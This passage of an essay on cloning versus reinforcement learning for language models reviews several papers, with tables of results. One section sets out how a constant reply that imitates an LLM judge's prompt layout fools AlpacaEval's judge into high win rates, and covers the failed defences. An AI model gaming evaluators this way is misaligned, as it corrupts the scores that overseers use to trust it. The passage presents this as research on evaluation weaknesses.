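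In practice the longer route did better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, starting both routes from the same fine-tuned model and using the same comparisons. In the longer route, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Only the training pairs differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route led by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether training used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

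Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model needs less data to learn. In a maze, for example, a learner can recognise a good path by checking only that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but it has to know the right direction at every junction to produce one. The learner then uses the simple rule for judging to develop a policy through practice. In line with this, the reward models predicted held-out preferences better than the scores implied by a policy trained on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy also selected summaries about as well as a large one.

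The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and practice improved the win rate by about 1 point. They also scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge can't do without knowing the reference, and practice brought no improvement. These results support the explanation, although two-word summaries also leave less room for errors to accumulate and for one method to outperform another.

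The experiment compares two ways of using preferences, both starting from a cloned model, so the 10 to 12 points do not measure the gap between cloning and preference training.

### Memorising and generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) directly compared further cloning with reinforcement learning. The reward came from a program that checked answers, not from human preferences. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equalled 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to navigate city streets, using compass directions such as "north" during training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

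The table gives the success rate for cards and the share of correct steps for navigation, in per cent, under the changed rules. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of compute.

| Task | Starting model | After more cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
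| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The title of the paper overstates the card results. Reinforcement learning added only about three points to the card score, and most of the gap arose because further cloning destroyed an ability that the starting model had. The gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. Reinforcement learning improved the card score by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round. It also required cloning first. It failed in every run when applied directly to the original model, which rambled instead of answering in the required format.

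The cloned data had the same flaw as the demonstrations in MAGICAL and Labyrinth. If face cards are worth 10 in every example, "read the rule in the prompt" and "count face cards as 10" fit the examples equally well.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this flaw explains the failure, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After ordinary cloning, a model told to use numbers for the four moves never solved a puzzle. But when Lin and colleagues gave it the new instructions and scored its answers by the old ones, it solved 93%, so it could still do the puzzle but was ignoring the new instructions.

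They then gave the moves random names in every training example and, separately, added written reasoning to the demonstrations. The table shows a Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Cloning, varied names | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| Cloning, with reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
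| Cloning, both changes | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 |

The experiment shows that cloning can generalise to new instructions. It is weaker evidence that cloning beats reinforcement learning. On Sokoban, a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning solved only 43% of the original puzzles, against 99% for the best clone, so that model was probably undertrained. Lin and colleagues also chose the best version of each method by its average score on the tests. The written reasoning came from another model, which they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct answers.

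### How much of the gap is in the data

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted that reinforcement learning usually trains on more data than cloning. Their reinforcement learning setup sampled eight attempts at each maths problem, while the clone trained on one correct solution. Reinforcement learning on maths raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and clones trained on one solution per problem did not reach 43.8.

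The gap between the clone and reinforcement learning nearly closed when the clone trained on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000. It closed completely when Hou and colleagues added 98,000 incorrect attempts, perhaps because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. The clone did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its data came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% came from a larger model.

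Part of the original gap may come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, one of the clones 1.1%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 45.7%. The clone's score is far below chance, which suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find an answer in its text. This test accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

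Training time matters too. Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer from maths to other subjects after one pass through 20,000 worked solutions. Over eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then rose above the original model's. With the same number of training steps, 2,500 solutions seen eight times gave 60% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 47% for 20,000 seen once. The gains depended on good solutions and a capable model. The fine-tuned models reasoned at greater length, but they also complied with more harmful requests.

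*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a reason why reinforcement learning does less damage to old abilities than cloning does. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to find the solution closest to the model's existing behaviour. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Rewarding both correct answers equally can raise their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. Cloning a demonstrator who always gives the rarer one raises that answer's probability to 1. Both policies are now always right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.92 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after cloning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence determines how much a model forgets.

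This would also explain why Hou and colleagues got better transfer from demonstrations by a retrained version of the same model than from those of a larger model. The replies to Chu and colleagues show that a clone can acquire most of what reinforcement learning achieves, but two of them rely on demonstrations that reinforcement learning produced, so someone still has to find good answers before a model can copy them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) draws a similar practical conclusion for models that process images, and tries to close the gap with reinforcement learning by filtering the demonstrations.

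### Automatic judges and the constant reply

Human comparisons are slow, so many developers use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, has 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed reference model and picks the better answer.

Such judges tend to favour long answers. According to figures in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chose the longer answer 68% of the time on an earlier AlpacaEval set, and people did so 64% of the time. People therefore share much of this preference, and some long answers are better. But a model can gain points just by writing more. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for this with a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

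Zheng and colleagues showed that a model can win by giving the same reply to every prompt, even though a human judge would always reject that reply. Replies consisting only of claims to be excellent won less than 1% of the time. The automated judge receives the instruction and both answers as a single document. The successful reply imitated the layout of that document, so the judge failed to detect where the answer ended and no longer compared the real answers.

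This reply had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. The rate rose to 86.5% after an automated search for a better opening, which used none of the benchmark's own instructions. The best verified ordinary model had 57.5%. Length control raised the reply's score because the reply was short. Without that correction, its win rate after the search was 76.9%.

The correction for length therefore did nothing against this attack. Zheng and colleagues report no fix by the benchmark's maintainers, but they tried two defences themselves. Keeping the exact wording of the judge's document secret failed, since a reply developed on paraphrased versions still won 92% of the time with a smaller judge. A filter for improbable text let the simpler version of the reply through. Checking whether a model's answers change with the prompt would catch a constant reply, but someone determined to cheat could vary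 the wording.

The constant reply is a useful control, like the constant reward on Hopper. A high score from such a judge is weak evidence unless people have read some of the answers, though the control doesn't show that ordinary models reach their scores by cheating.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Researchers also test reward models before training a policy with them. *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts, each with a good and a bad answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. A reward model passes an item if it scores the good answer higher.

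*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. The paper introduces a competing benchmark, but its finding fits other results. NotYourRL's reward model in BASALT was accurate but didn't help, whereas InstructGPT's reward models helped a great deal despite predicting the contractors' choices only about 72% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so 72% was close to the practical limit.

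*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It uses new prompts written by people, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests of the finished policies. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), its 1,865 cases cover factual accuracy, staying on topic, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties. Each case, except those in the ties category, has one good answer and three bad ones.

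Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, but the drop doesn't measure how much harder the new prompts are, because the format alone could account for much of it. A model that ranks any single pair correctly 90% of the time would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent.

Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with performance in later use. This correlation is the right property to check, and the first RewardBench had lost it among the best models. RewardBench 2 may lose it too, because a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, including ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes, while the benchmark's answers stay the same. Other benchmarks test for particular mistakes, such as RM-Bench, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes. It tests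 whether a reward model detects small changes in content and scores answers without being biased by style.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a bandit, the simplest kind in reinforcement learning. The model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one reward, and the episode ends. Writing the answer takes many steps, but each only adds a token to the text, so the model can predict the effect of every step perfectly.

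The main advantage of adversarial methods over cloning is that practice teaches the learner about its environment. In Hopper, for example, a simulated robot learns how its body responds to forces, which the recordings may not have shown. This advantage does not apply to a language model that practises single answers, because it learns nothing new about its environment, so Swamy and colleagues needed a different explanation for why practice helps.

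The usual argument about recovering from mistakes is also weaker for language models. DAgger helps when the expert could repair the learner's mistake, but a model that can't delete a wrong word has few ways to repair it. Models that reason in writing are an exception, since they can notice an error and start again. Ren and colleagues found more self-checking in correct answers as their fine-tuned models recovered. For models that reason in writing, demonstrations of mistakes and corrections may be as useful as they were for the soft robot in the blood-vessel mazes.

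An agent that uses tools is much closer to a robot than a model that only writes text is. It runs programs whose output it can't fully predict, then uses that output to decide what to do next. Some of its actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone. The agent can therefore reach situations that no demonstration covers, and it can learn through practice how the tools respond. Swamy and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to have a larger advantage in such tasks, but they didn't test this.

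The two multi-step tasks in the debate gave opposite results. In the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 81% to 92%. If a route had ten steps and errors were independent, that would raise the chance of completing it from 12% to 43%. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Lin and colleagues' clones did better than reinforcement learning. But in Sokoban the player sees the whole board and each move has a predictable effect, so the game lacks the uncertainty that makes a tool-using agent's work difficult.
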